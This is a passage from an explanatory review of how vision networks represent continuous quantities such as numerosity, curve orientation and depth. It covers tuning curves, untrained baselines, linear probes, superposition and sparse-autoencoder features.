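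Nasr and colleagues averaged the tuning curves of all units with the same preferred number. On an ordinary number axis, the averaged curves fell more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones, and they were wider for larger preferred numbers. On a logarithmic axis, they were more symmetrical, and their width varied little with preferred number. For example, if such a curve for 4 drops to half its height at 2 and 8, the curve for 10 drops to half its height at about 5 and 20. Square-root and cube-root axes fitted the curves about as well as the logarithmic one, so the data support a compressed scale but don't show that it is logarithmic.

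Averaging the response curves of units that peak at the same value produces a peak there even if the responses are pure noise. The gradual fall on both sides is better evidence of tuning, because noise would leave the rest of the averaged curve flat.

About a third of the selective units (1,243) preferred 1 or 30, the ends of the range. Such a unit's response may simply rise or fall with number across the range. Nasr et al. counted one of these units as monotonic if a straight line explained more than half of the variation in its tuning curve. By that rule, only 0.5% of the layer, or roughly 190 units, was monotonic. They concluded that monotonic units are negligible, and setting them to zero in the last three layers had no important effect on the share of tuned units or their curves.

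The rule misses many curves that only rise or only fall. Suppose a unit's response is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dots. The response always falls as n increases, but a straight line explains only about 46% of its variation over the 16 numbers tested, so the unit doesn't count as monotonic. The rule also excludes every unit whose response depends on the stimulus set.

### Can these units tell numbers apart?

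To test whether the selected units were useful, Nasr and colleagues trained a small second network to decide from the units' activations whether two images showed the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and monkeys, it made more mistakes when the two numbers were close together and, for a given difference, when both numbers were large. Without the monotonic units, accuracy was 77%.

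On the pairs it got wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on the pairs it got right. This links the tuning to the decision only weakly, because a display that is unusual in some other way could both weaken the responses and cause the mistake. The test would also be more informative with a comparison to 3,601 units from the same layer that had failed the selection. Without that comparison, the 81% result shows that the selected units carry information about number, but not that they carry more than other units in the layer.

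*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) describes a more specific test. Some units in the network respond most to an empty display, and removing them impaired its judgments of zero in particular. A similar test for depth, which has not been tried, would be to remove units tuned to 3 m and look for damage near 3 m.

### Number tuning without any training

In the conference abstract *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) report number tuning in a network without learned filter patterns. They took a trained AlexNet and shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer, which destroys the learned patterns but keeps the same set of values. They used displays of 1 to 30 dots in three controlled sets.

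The full study, by Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, followed in 2021. They propose that a peaked unit arises when it adds up the activity of units that rise with number and units that fall with it. An invented example shows how this can work. Neither input below prefers a number in the middle of the range:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
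| Rising unit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Falling unit | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Equal weights, minus 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rising unit doubled, minus 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the unit replaces negative sums with zero, as most units in these networks do. Giving the rising unit twice the weight moves the peak from 4 to 8, so random weights can produce units with many different preferred numbers. The inputs' response curves must bend somewhere to produce a peak, because the sum of two straight lines is another straight line.

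Units whose responses rise with the number of dots are easy to explain in a network with random weights, without assuming that the network counts. Even a random filter responds to edges, and displays with more dots tend to have more edge.

The mechanism seems to conflict with the finding that removing monotonic units left the tuned ones intact. But Nasr et al. defined monotonic units so narrowly that most of the rising and falling units in their network may have survived the removal. A proper test would remove every unit whose response only rises or only falls, whatever the shape of its slope and even if it also depends on the stimulus set.

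### Too few images for too many units?

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang and Wu argue that the number-selective units are a result of the small sample of images. They repeated the analysis of variance on the object-recognition network with more images for each combination of number and stimulus set. With 20 images instead of seven, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

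They also found that 12.8% of units in a network with random weights were number-selective, a larger share than in the trained network, and that the averaged curves had similar peaks. That share fell in the same way as they added images. Zhang and Wu consider it absurd for an untrained network to have number-selective units, and conclude that the method is flawed. Kim and colleagues think much the same observation may explain why newborn animals have a sense of number.

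The disappearance of the units is evidence against the original claim, but it doesn't show that their responses to number were noise. Units with random responses would pass the selection about 1% of the time, however many images were used, and a real effect of number becomes easier to detect with more images. For the share to reach zero, nearly every unit must have failed the other two criteria because its response also depended on the stimulus set. Seven images per condition were too few to reveal that dependence.

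Total outline length could produce that pattern, because it grows with number in both sets of circles, about 30-fold in one and 5.5-fold in the other. A unit that responded to outline length would show a strong effect of number and a weaker interaction that only a larger sample would detect.

The units respond to both number and the appearance of the dots, but the test doesn't measure how much each contributes. With enough data, a strict test for zero effect will reject any unit that appearance affects even slightly. It would be more useful to report how much of each unit's variation is associated with number and how much with the stimulus set and the interaction, which the analysis of variance already provides.

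Units can pass the strict test, however. Zhang and Wu trained a network with the same design to name the number of dots, using 9,600 images from the three sets. The network was correct on 95.6% of new images of the same kind, and 68.4% of the units in its last layer were number-selective. With 100 images per condition, the share was still about 60%. This training directly rewards responses that ignore which set an image comes from.

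Even these units may respond to number only in familiar displays. When Zhang and Wu let object size vary 50% more than in training, accuracy was 95.3% for one object, 76.3% for six and 36.3% for 30.

### What training adds

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet with random weights to AlexNet trained to recognize objects in photographs. The share of number-selective units in the last convolutional layer was slightly lower in the trained network, at 5.7% compared with 7.7%. But these units were more sharply tuned after training, with a selectivity index of 0.948 compared with 0.569.

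Sharper tuning made little difference to simple comparisons. Cho and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the layer's activity to tell which of two displays had more dots. It was 84.5% accurate with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one.

The two networks differed on a harder task. Each display mixed white and black dots, and the classifier had to pick the display with the larger proportion of white dots. In some pairs, the correct display had fewer white dots. For example, three of four dots might be white in one display and five of ten in the other. The untrained network was right on 49.9% of those pairs, no better than guessing, and the trained network was right on 60.6%. Young children also do badly when number and proportion conflict, and they improve with age.

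An accuracy of 60.6% is still poor, but the comparison shows that the share of selective units is a bad measure of what a network has learned about number. Cho et al. attribute the improvement to how the whole layer represents number and proportion. Training made these representations more distinct in all 12 networks they tested, and training without category labels had a similar effect.

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) also finds a difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, in how groups of units represent the number of objects in realistic scenes. The authors suggest that this difference comes from learning to separate objects from their background. Dots on a plain background don't need this separation, which may be why networks with random weights do so well on them.

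Training on unlabeled images of countable items can also produce a number code. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trained networks only to compress and reconstruct pictures of 1 to 50 black squares. They varied how much information the compressed version could hold, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated that storing the exact position and size of 50 squares takes about 511 nats.

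A linear model then predicted the number of squares from the compressed version. The average error fell as a power law of capacity, reaching 1.71 squares at 5,000 nats. Networks with little capacity underestimated large numbers, as people do when they see a display only briefly. At the highest capacity, performance was close to that of a network trained with the correct numbers.

A linear model could succeed by combining several values that each rise a little with number, so its success doesn't show that any single unit is tuned to number. The training pictures also contained little besides squares that varied in number, size and position, so learning to reconstruct them comes close to learning to represent those properties.

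### Drawing curves at every angle

The evidence for curve orientation is much stronger. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each unit is again a whole channel, in this case from an early layer called 3b. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and less to curves turned away from it. Orientation covers the full 360°, because an arc that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards.

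Researchers drew curves by computer at many orientations and radii and measured each unit's activation for every combination. The best drawings raised a unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for ordinary images. Each unit responded most strongly to one range of orientations, but it responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

A unit responded over a wider range of orientations when the curve was tight. A tight arc turns through more directions over the same length, so more of its rotations contain a piece that fits the unit's preferred arc. Testing orientation at only one radius wouldn't have revealed this.

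The drawings also exposed a weakness, in that some barely visible differences in angle or radius changed a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A curve averaged over many images would hide these jumps.

Because the units also responded weakly to straight edges, Cammarata et al. checked whether any shape with the right orientation would activate them. They drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when one of the lines matched part of its preferred arc, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that arc. The response grew as they rounded the corner into a smooth curve. Changing the colour or whether the shape was filled made little difference.

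### Do ten units cover the circle?

Cammarata and colleagues compared the units by taking photographs that strongly activated one of them and rotating the photographs step by step. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. Plotted together, the units' responses form bell-shaped curves spaced around the circle of orientations. This is good evidence that the units detect the same thing at different orientations, because rotating a photograph doesn't change its content.

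The coverage is incomplete. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36° apart, but the plot for layer 3b shows two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata et al. point to other units in the network that respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to the layer and measures the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some of these features respond to orientations in the gaps, so the network did represent those orientations, but across several units instead of in one. A survey of single units would have missed them, and could also miss a depth range for which no unit has a clear peak.

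### What ordinary photographs show

Testing a unit only with drawn curves can't show whether it also responds to something unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Testing that unit only with drawings of cat faces at different angles would make it seem to respond to cat faces alone.

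For curve unit 379, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. He labelled each one as a curve at the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve turned by more than 45°, or no curve. The sample covered the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Activations near zero came mostly from photographs with straight lines or no arc, and curves turned by more than 45° gave the most negative values before the unit's cutoff at zero.

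Strong activations are very rare, though. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When each photograph is weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activity. The other 45% comes from pictures that didn't look like curves to the person labelling them.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute this largely to labelling errors. They worked out which units in the previous layer had driven the activation, generated pictures of what those units respond to, and found faint curves that the labelling had missed. They may well be right, but their method uses the network's response to overrule the human label, so it would tend to find curves wherever the unit is active. A more independent check would be to have several people relabel the doubtful photographs, with the suspected curve outlined in some and a random line outlined in others.

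They also generated images from scratch, changing the pixels to maximize the unit's activation. The results were always curves, even with a term in the procedure that rewarded variety. Everything in a generated image is there because it raises the activation, so the unit is not merely responding to something that accompanies curves in photographs. The method is less informative about weak activations, which could have a different cause.

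### Reading the weights and building a replacement

Olah and colleagues then looked at the input that the units in 3b get from simpler curve units in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects one of these simpler units to a 3b unit with the same orientation, and the large positive weights lie along an arc of the preferred shape. The 3b unit therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at the places where they would join into a longer one.

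In the next layer, curve units feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, so the network uses them to detect curved things.

The account simplifies the wiring by showing weights that combine two successive steps and leave out the cutoff at zero between them. Olah and colleagues also don't understand the role of many small weights, and they don't claim to have ruled out rare responses to other things.

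In the most demanding check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rebuilt the units for *Curve Circuits* (2021). They set the weights of a small network by hand, following their description of how edges become lines and lines become curves. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well. If the description had left out something essential about orientation, copying it into weights would probably not have worked.

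### How the evidence for depth compares

The three quantities have had quite different tests:

| | Depth | Number | Curve orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs with measured depth | Drawn dots in three controlled sets | Drawn curves, rotated photographs and hand-labelled photographs |
| New images | Response curves recomputed on test photographs | Matching task on new displays; selection and curves from the same 336 images | Agreement between several kinds of image |
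| Untrained network | Not reported | Equal or larger share of selective units | Not reported |
| Wiring | Not examined | Rising and falling inputs proposed | Traced through the weights and rebuilt by hand |

The number studies show why the lack of an untrained baseline matters for depth. In a network with random weights, 12.8% of a layer's units were tuned to number, more than the 9.6% that had seemed to result from learning to recognize objects. The baseline matters less for curve orientation, because the weights show how the tuning arises.

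The dispute over number-tuned units also suggests a better way to analyze responses to depth photographs. One could treat depth bin and scene type as the two factors and test whether a unit's response curve has the same shape in kitchens as in corridors. The sizes of the effects would matter more than their statistical significance.

Tracing the wiring would be the hardest test to repeat on the depth units. Cammarata and colleagues expected it to take a week for the curve units, but it took months, even though they traced only ten units, a few layers from the pixels. The depth units in Hu's network come after an encoder of 50 or more layers. Tracing their connections forwards is more practical, because only the refining module lies between them and the depth map. One could check whether the weights leading out of a unit tuned to 3 m shift the prediction towards 3 m, and whether units tuned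 to neighbouring depths have similar outgoing weights.

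## How a whole layer represents a continuous quantity

Response curves describe units one at a time. A unit with a peak at 3 m shows that its layer separates surfaces near 3 m from the rest, and that the next layer can use this distinction through a single weight. If no unit in a layer has a peak, the layer may contain no information about depth, or the information may be spread over many units whose individual curves have no clear shape.

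### Three codes for depth

At one location in an image, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. If the depth of the surface there increases while everything else about it stays the same, the point moves. The shape of its path depends on how the layer encodes depth.

In a straight-line code, the point representing the layer's activations moves in one fixed direction as depth increases. The simplest case is a single unit whose activation is proportional to depth. The direction can also be diagonal to the axes, so that, for example, a hundred units each rise or fall slightly. Other properties of the image also affect those units, so perhaps no single unit tracks depth well.

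In a range code, each unit covers its own range of depths, so as depth changes, the point representing the layer's activations moves from one unit's axis towards the next. This path bends and needs a new dimension for every range. In a curved code, the path also bends, but it stays within a few dimensions, like an arc drawn on a sheet of paper.

| Code | Activations at 1 m, 2 m and 3 m | Distance between the 1 m and 2 m points | Distance between the 1 m and 3 m points |
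|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, one unit | 1; 2; 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ranges, three units | (1, 0, 0); (0, 1, 0); (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Half circle, two units | (1, 0); (0, 1); (−1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |

In the half-circle example, the first unit's response is monotonic and the second's peaks at 2 m, so one smooth path can produce both kinds of response curve.

In the straight-line code, the distance between the activations for two depths grows in proportion to the difference in depth, whereas in the range code, the activations for any two ranges that don't overlap are equally far apart. One could therefore learn something about a layer's code without looking at any single unit, by averaging the layer's activations within each depth bin and measuring the distances between the averages.

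### From monotonic units to a peak and back

A network can turn one code into another in a single step. Write relu(x) for the usual cutoff, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose three units respond to depth d as relu(d − 2), relu(d − 3) and relu(d − 4). Each one is silent up to some depth and then rises steadily. A unit in the next layer combines them with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

| Depth d (m) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
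|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(d − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| relu(d − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| relu(d − 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| relu(d − 2) − 2 relu(d − 3) + relu(d − 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

This produces a range-selective unit that peaks at 3 m, using only monotonic units. The three thresholds could all come from one straight-line code, because each unit only has to subtract a different constant from the same depth signal.

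Converting peaked units back to a depth is even easier. For ten units centred on 1 m, 2 m and so on up to 10 m, the sum of their activations, each multiplied by its unit's centre, equals the depth anywhere between 1 and 10 m. At 3.4 m, for example, the 3 m unit has an activation of 0.6 and the 4 m unit 0.4, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. A layer of range-selective units therefore also contains a direction along which depth increases.

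A range code makes some later computations simpler. If the next layer has to compute 1/d, it can weight each peaked unit by one divided by its centre. At 3.4 m, where the 3 m unit responds at 0.6 and the 4 m unit at 0.4, this gives 0.6/3 + 0.4/4, or 0.30, close to the exact value of 0.294. Weighting a straight-line code can only produce another straight line. A range code can also represent two candidate depths at once, for example at the edge of a chair, where the 2 m and 6 m units could both be half active, whereas a straight-line code could represent only one value, such as 4 m. Finding range-selective units therefore indicates what the next layer could easily compute, but not whether it computes it.

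DINOv2, the vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, seems to convert between codes in this way for position in the image. Fel et al. trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognize which part of the image an activation came from. The classifier's weights for different positions spread over many dimensions in early layers but only about two in the last layers, enough for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Fel et al. compare this to a change from place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at one particular spot, to a coordinate system. However, the number of dimensions alone doesn't show that early units are tuned to single positions.

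### Rotating a layer's axes

A network's units are only one possible set of axes for its activation space. Rotating the axes replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. In the next example, four units each respond to one of four depths. After the rotation, each new value is half the sum of the old activations, with some of their signs reversed.

| Depth | Original activations | After rotation |
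|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 m | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| 6 m | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 8 m | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

Each original unit has a depth selectivity of 1. Each rotated unit has a depth selectivity of 0, because its responses all have the same size and the score ignores minus signs. Depth is still exactly as easy to read from the rotated units. A weighted sum of the activations gives the depth in metres, with weights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the original units and 10, −2, −4 and 0 for the rotated ones. For the 4 m surface, the rotated activations give 0.5 × 10 + (−0.5) × (−2) + 0.5 × (−4) = 4.

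The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights can include the reverse rotation, which leaves its output unchanged. Two layers can therefore produce the same output in later layers even if every unit is range-selective in one and none is in the other.

The original axes can still matter in some networks. Layers D and MFF end by setting negative values to zero in each unit separately, so rotating the values before this cutoff would change the result. This can make training more likely to align useful distinctions with single units. Consistent with this, removing units from an image classifier did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions. In a transformer, the running total that each block adds to has no such cutoff, so there is less reason to expect its single units to be meaningful.

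### One unit, several features

A layer can also represent more features than it has units. A feature is any property that the network encodes, such as "about 3 m away" or "window frame". In superposition, one unit helps encode several features. Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in 2022.

Two units can represent three features if the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120° apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of its direction with the two activations, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both features read at half strength because they interfere with each other, so the scheme works well only if few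 features are present at once.

Superposition can give a unit's response curve more than one peak. If a unit contributes to both "about 3 m away" and "window frame", and most window frames in the photographs are 6 m away, its curve has peaks at 3 m and 6 m. This could explain why You et al. found units that were active at several unrelated depths, though their measurements don't test this explanation.

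The features that Fel and colleagues extracted from DINOv2 were each spread across many units. They measured how concentrated each feature's direction was on a few units, using a score that would be 1 for a feature confined to one unit and about 0.2 for a random direction. The extracted features scored only slightly above random directions. Fel and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts. This is well supported for DINOv2, but it may not hold for convolutional depth networks, whose layers are built differently.

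### Reading depth with a linear probe

A linear probe estimates depth from the whole layer at once. It multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the sum predicts the depth as well as possible.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes on Stable Diffusion v1, which generates pictures from written descriptions. In this experiment, the model started from random noise and removed some of it at each of 15 steps. It was trained on images and captions but no depth maps.

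Generated pictures have no ground-truth depth, so the researchers used MiDaS, an existing depth network, to supply the depth labels. They generated 1,000 pictures, discarded those that were offensive, distorted or showed no depth, and kept 246 for training and 371 for testing. They then trained a separate probe for each self-attention layer at each step. The table gives the RMS errors in MiDaS's relative units, not metres.

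| Source of the activations | Step 5 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, average over layers | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The separate network that compresses and decodes images | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best layer | Not reported | 0.95 |

The comparison with random weights is needed because a layer has hundreds of activations per location, and a probe can find a combination that fits by chance. The gap between 0.47 and 0.95 shows that the probe depends on what the network learned. The probe could also read depth early. In one picture of a hotel room, it recovered the layout at step 5, when the decoded image was still mostly noise. MiDaS couldn't recover it from the decoded image until step 11.

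A linear probe can recover depth accurately even when the layer does not represent depth along a straight line. For example, a weighted sum can recover depth from units that each respond most strongly at a particular depth. A probe can also do well when the representation is curved. If depths from 0 to 10 m lie evenly along a half circle, the best linear probe explains 98.6% of their variation, and its largest error is just under a metre, at the two ends. Plotting the probe's error against depth would reveal the curve, which cannot be seen from a single accuracy score.

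### Changing depth with the same probe

As with response curves, a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the network was generating a picture:

1. Take the depth map of the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The pictures are 512 pixels wide.
2. During the first three steps, adjust the activations of every self-attention layer until the probes predict the shifted map.
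3. Let the network finish the picture from the same noise and the same description.
4. Apply MiDaS to the new picture and compare its depth map with the shifted one.

The experiment used five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures. The median RMS error relative to the shifted depth map was 0.63 for the new picture's depth map and 1.02 for the original's, so the activations that the probe reads do influence the layout of the picture.

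It is less certain that the activations influence the output because they encode depth. A shifted depth map also moves the outline of every object, so activations that only encoded where objects are could produce much of the effect. There was also no comparison with equally large changes in random directions. The adjustment used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the change to each activation separately, so the changes didn't stay exactly along the direction the probe had found.

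A smaller experiment comes closer to testing depth. Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther away in stages, and in their examples the new object receded into the scene. In one example it also shrank, but they had made distant objects smaller in the target map, so the network may not have produced the shrinking itself. They show only a few pictures because they had to edit each map by hand.

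### Probes on newer vision models

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) describes a fair comparison of probes across video models, in which the models stay fixed and each gets the same small probe and the same training examples for predicting depth maps. Probe size matters because, as *SeeSE3* (2026) notes, a powerful decoder may show that a model's features contain geometric information without showing how those features are organized.

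Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, found a curved code for a different quantity, the direction from which a camera views a scene. Each rendered scene contained a red and a blue sphere. As the camera moved around them, the renderer kept the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels, so a probe could not read the direction from their positions. For each of eight vision models, Ding subtracted the activations at one sphere from those at the other. As the viewing angle α changed, part of this difference followed a circle with coordinates cos α and sin α, in the same plane for every scene.

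In PixArt-α, an image generator, the plane fitted to the difference between the two spheres' activations explained 71% of the variation, while a plane fitted to one sphere's activations explained only 5%. A response curve would miss most of a code like this because it uses the activation at only one location at a time.

Ding also tested whether the probes only worked for familiar camera positions. For comparison, a small network predicted the angle from measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas. These are the average errors:

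| Source of the prediction | Within the range of training cameras | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DINOv2 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measured spheres and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Within the familiar range of angles, a few simple image measurements predicted the angle as well as any model did, so a probe's accuracy there is poor evidence that a model represents more than simple image cues. Depth probes also need testing outside the familiar range, for example with a camera at a height that was not in the training images. Even for viewing direction, no single plane worked for every scene when Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects.

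Removing the variation within PixArt-α's plane at one block raised the error of a probe at the next block from 7° to 37°, while removing six other dimensions with at least as much variation raised it only to 9°. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about direction through the plane. But when Ding set the plane's coordinates during image generation to turn the view by 90° or 180°, it turned by at most 7°. The edit instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. A network can thus pass a quantity that a probe can read to later blocks without that quantity controlling the output.

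Linear probes can also read a quantity equally well from models that encode it differently. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, trained linear probes on fourteen models to predict how far the fingers are bent in photographs of hands. For five of the models, the probes each explained about 55% of the variation in bending. But the representations in two of those five had a similarity of only 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical. This measure ignores rotations, so the two models differed in more than their choice of axes.

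Shkolnikov also compared a probe with a model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe's average error was 7.3°, while the best written answers had an average error of 20.0°. This suggests that the model doesn't use all the information it has, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 6,400 labelled hands. Judging by how much variation the probe explains, always guessing the average angle would give an error of roughly 10°, so a large part of the gap may come from the probe having learned which angles are common.

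One measure from neuroscience does not depend on single units. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, measure how many randomly chosen mixtures of neurons a linear readout needs to recover a quantity within a fixed tolerance. Fewer mixtures mean a more efficient code. They divided the size and position of objects into five bins and analyzed recordings from monkeys. The readout needed fewer mixtures for V4, an intermediate visual area, than for the raw pixels, and fewer still for IT, a later area. Because the mixtures are random, a range code and a rotated copy of it would give the same result. The method would suit depth bins well, although Slatton et al. did not apply it to any artificial network.

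### When a sparse autoencoder divides a curve into ranges

If features share units, researchers can look for the features directly with a sparse autoencoder, which gives each feature its own direction. Its training loss combines the error in reconstructing the activations with a penalty for using many features or using them strongly.

A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty can create features that each respond to one range of a continuous quantity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on synthetic points spread around a circle. The autoencoders divided the circle into arcs, with each feature active only on its own arc, even though nothing in the data marked boundaries between arcs.

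The arcs shrink because adding features lowers the penalty. With four features pointing along the axes, the autoencoder reproduces a point at 45° by using two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. Adding a feature that points at 45° reduces the total to 1. With evenly spaced features and exact reconstruction, the highest total anywhere on the circle is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The gains get smaller, but each added feature still lowers the loss a little, even when there are already dozens.

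Michaud and colleagues worry that a common curve could use up features that would otherwise represent something rarer. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million of the properties in the data, because a single curve had used most of the remaining features. They don't claim that this happens in real networks. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders no longer divided the shape into arcs.

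A likely reason is that a feature becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, and that sum depends on both a point's angle from the feature's direction and its distance from the origin. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature covers 26° on either side of its direction for points at distance 1, but 63° at distance 2 and nothing at distance 0.5. Whether an autoencoder divides depth into ranges may therefore depend on how much the strength of a network's depth signal varies between images.

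In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a language model, Llama3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed only in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a day of the week, and recorded the activations of a middle layer. The activations for each quantity lay along a smooth curve or surface. Moving the activations along that curve or surface, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the words the model predicted.

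They then trained autoencoders of five designs on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. Many features were active only on stretches of a curve, and these stretches overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues liken these responses to neural tuning curves. Ideally, the same small group of features would be active along the whole curve, with only their proportions changing, so each would respond broadly. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than its number of dimensions required, so the features were partly redundant.

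A single peak in a feature's response can be misleading, as it would be for features that respond to years. Many of these features responded to the last digit and so became active again every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A feature that responds to 1957 may respond just as strongly to 1967, but it would look range-selective if tested only on the years from 1950 to 1959. This pattern may be specific to text, since years are written in digits and depths are not, but testing too short a range can be misleading for depth as well.

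Neither result involves images; one uses synthetic data and the other uses text. Still, they mean that range-selective features found by a sparse autoencoder may be partly artifacts of the autoencoder. A layer could represent depth along a smooth curve, with no boundaries and no selective units, and an autoencoder might still split the curve into pieces. The same concern applies to the features that filled the gaps between InceptionV1's curve units. It doesn't apply to the units of an ordinarily trained depth network, because no autoencoder produced them.

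Training autoencoders of several sizes and plotting each feature's response curve against depth would show whether the width of the ranges depends on the number of features. If doubling the number of features roughly halves the width, we can learn little about the network from the width. Bhalla and colleagues note that different sets of pieces can describe a curve equally well, so the boundaries between ranges may also move from one training run to the next. Training the same autoencoder twice would test this.

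They also propose a way to find which features belong to the same curve. For each activation vector, they record which features are on and which are off, then fit a model of how strongly each pair of features promotes or suppresses the other. Features that cover different parts of one curve are rarely on together, so the model shows them strongly suppressing each other. This method recovered the groups for temperature and colour without being given them, and found an unexpected group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work. The method might reveal a whole set of depth features in a depth network, where a survey would otherwise report only scattered members of the set.

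### Depth features in DINOv2

The closest study of images is again by Fel and colleagues. Their autoencoder learned roughly 42 times as many features as DINOv2's 768 units, and these features reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations. To make the features more stable between runs, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

They ranked the features by their contribution to a linear depth probe with weights w. The autoencoder rewrites a location's activations as Σ_j z_j D_j, where z_j is the activation of feature j and D_j is its direction. The predicted depth is therefore approximately

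Σ_j z_j (D_j · w)

so each feature adds its activation times a fixed number. A feature's score in the ranking is its average activation multiplied by this number. A feature with an average activation of 0.02 and a factor of 5 scores 0.1, which places it above one with an average of 0.5 and a factor of 0.1.

For depth, this ranking can give a high score to a feature that is equally active everywhere, even though it only adds the same constant to every prediction. Ranking features by how much their contributions vary would select the ones that distinguish near from far.

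The three families of depth features, for perspective, shadows and texture, differed in which of five image alterations affected them most:

| Family of features | Alterations that affected them most |
|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping the image; keeping only its fine detail |
| Shadow | A local median filter, which smooths away shadows |
| Texture | Blurring; the local median filter |

The families come from a two-dimensional map that places features with similar reactions close together, so their boundaries are approximate. The median filter also affected two of the families, which makes the shadow label less certain than the perspective label.

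If a perspective feature is equally active on a corridor wall at 2 m and at 20 m, whatever reads DINOv2's activations (here, the probe) has to combine the cues into a distance, because DINOv2 has not done so.

Fel and colleagues also found that, for many object categories, one of the most important features was active everywhere except on the object. When they masked parts of the picture, covering the object deactivated the feature. In a transformer, an activation map therefore shows where a feature is active, which can differ from the part of the picture that activates it. A response curve pairs each activation with the depth at the same location, so for such a feature it would describe the depth of the background.

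None of these studies plots how the units or features of a current depth model, such as MoGe-3, respond to depth. Many current models start from large pre-trained transformers, which could hold separate depth cues, as DINOv2 seems to. Range-selective or monotonic responses might then appear only in the layers that training for depth adds or changes. Plotting response curves for the pre-trained transformer and the depth-trained layers, using the same labelled photographs, would show where the change happens.
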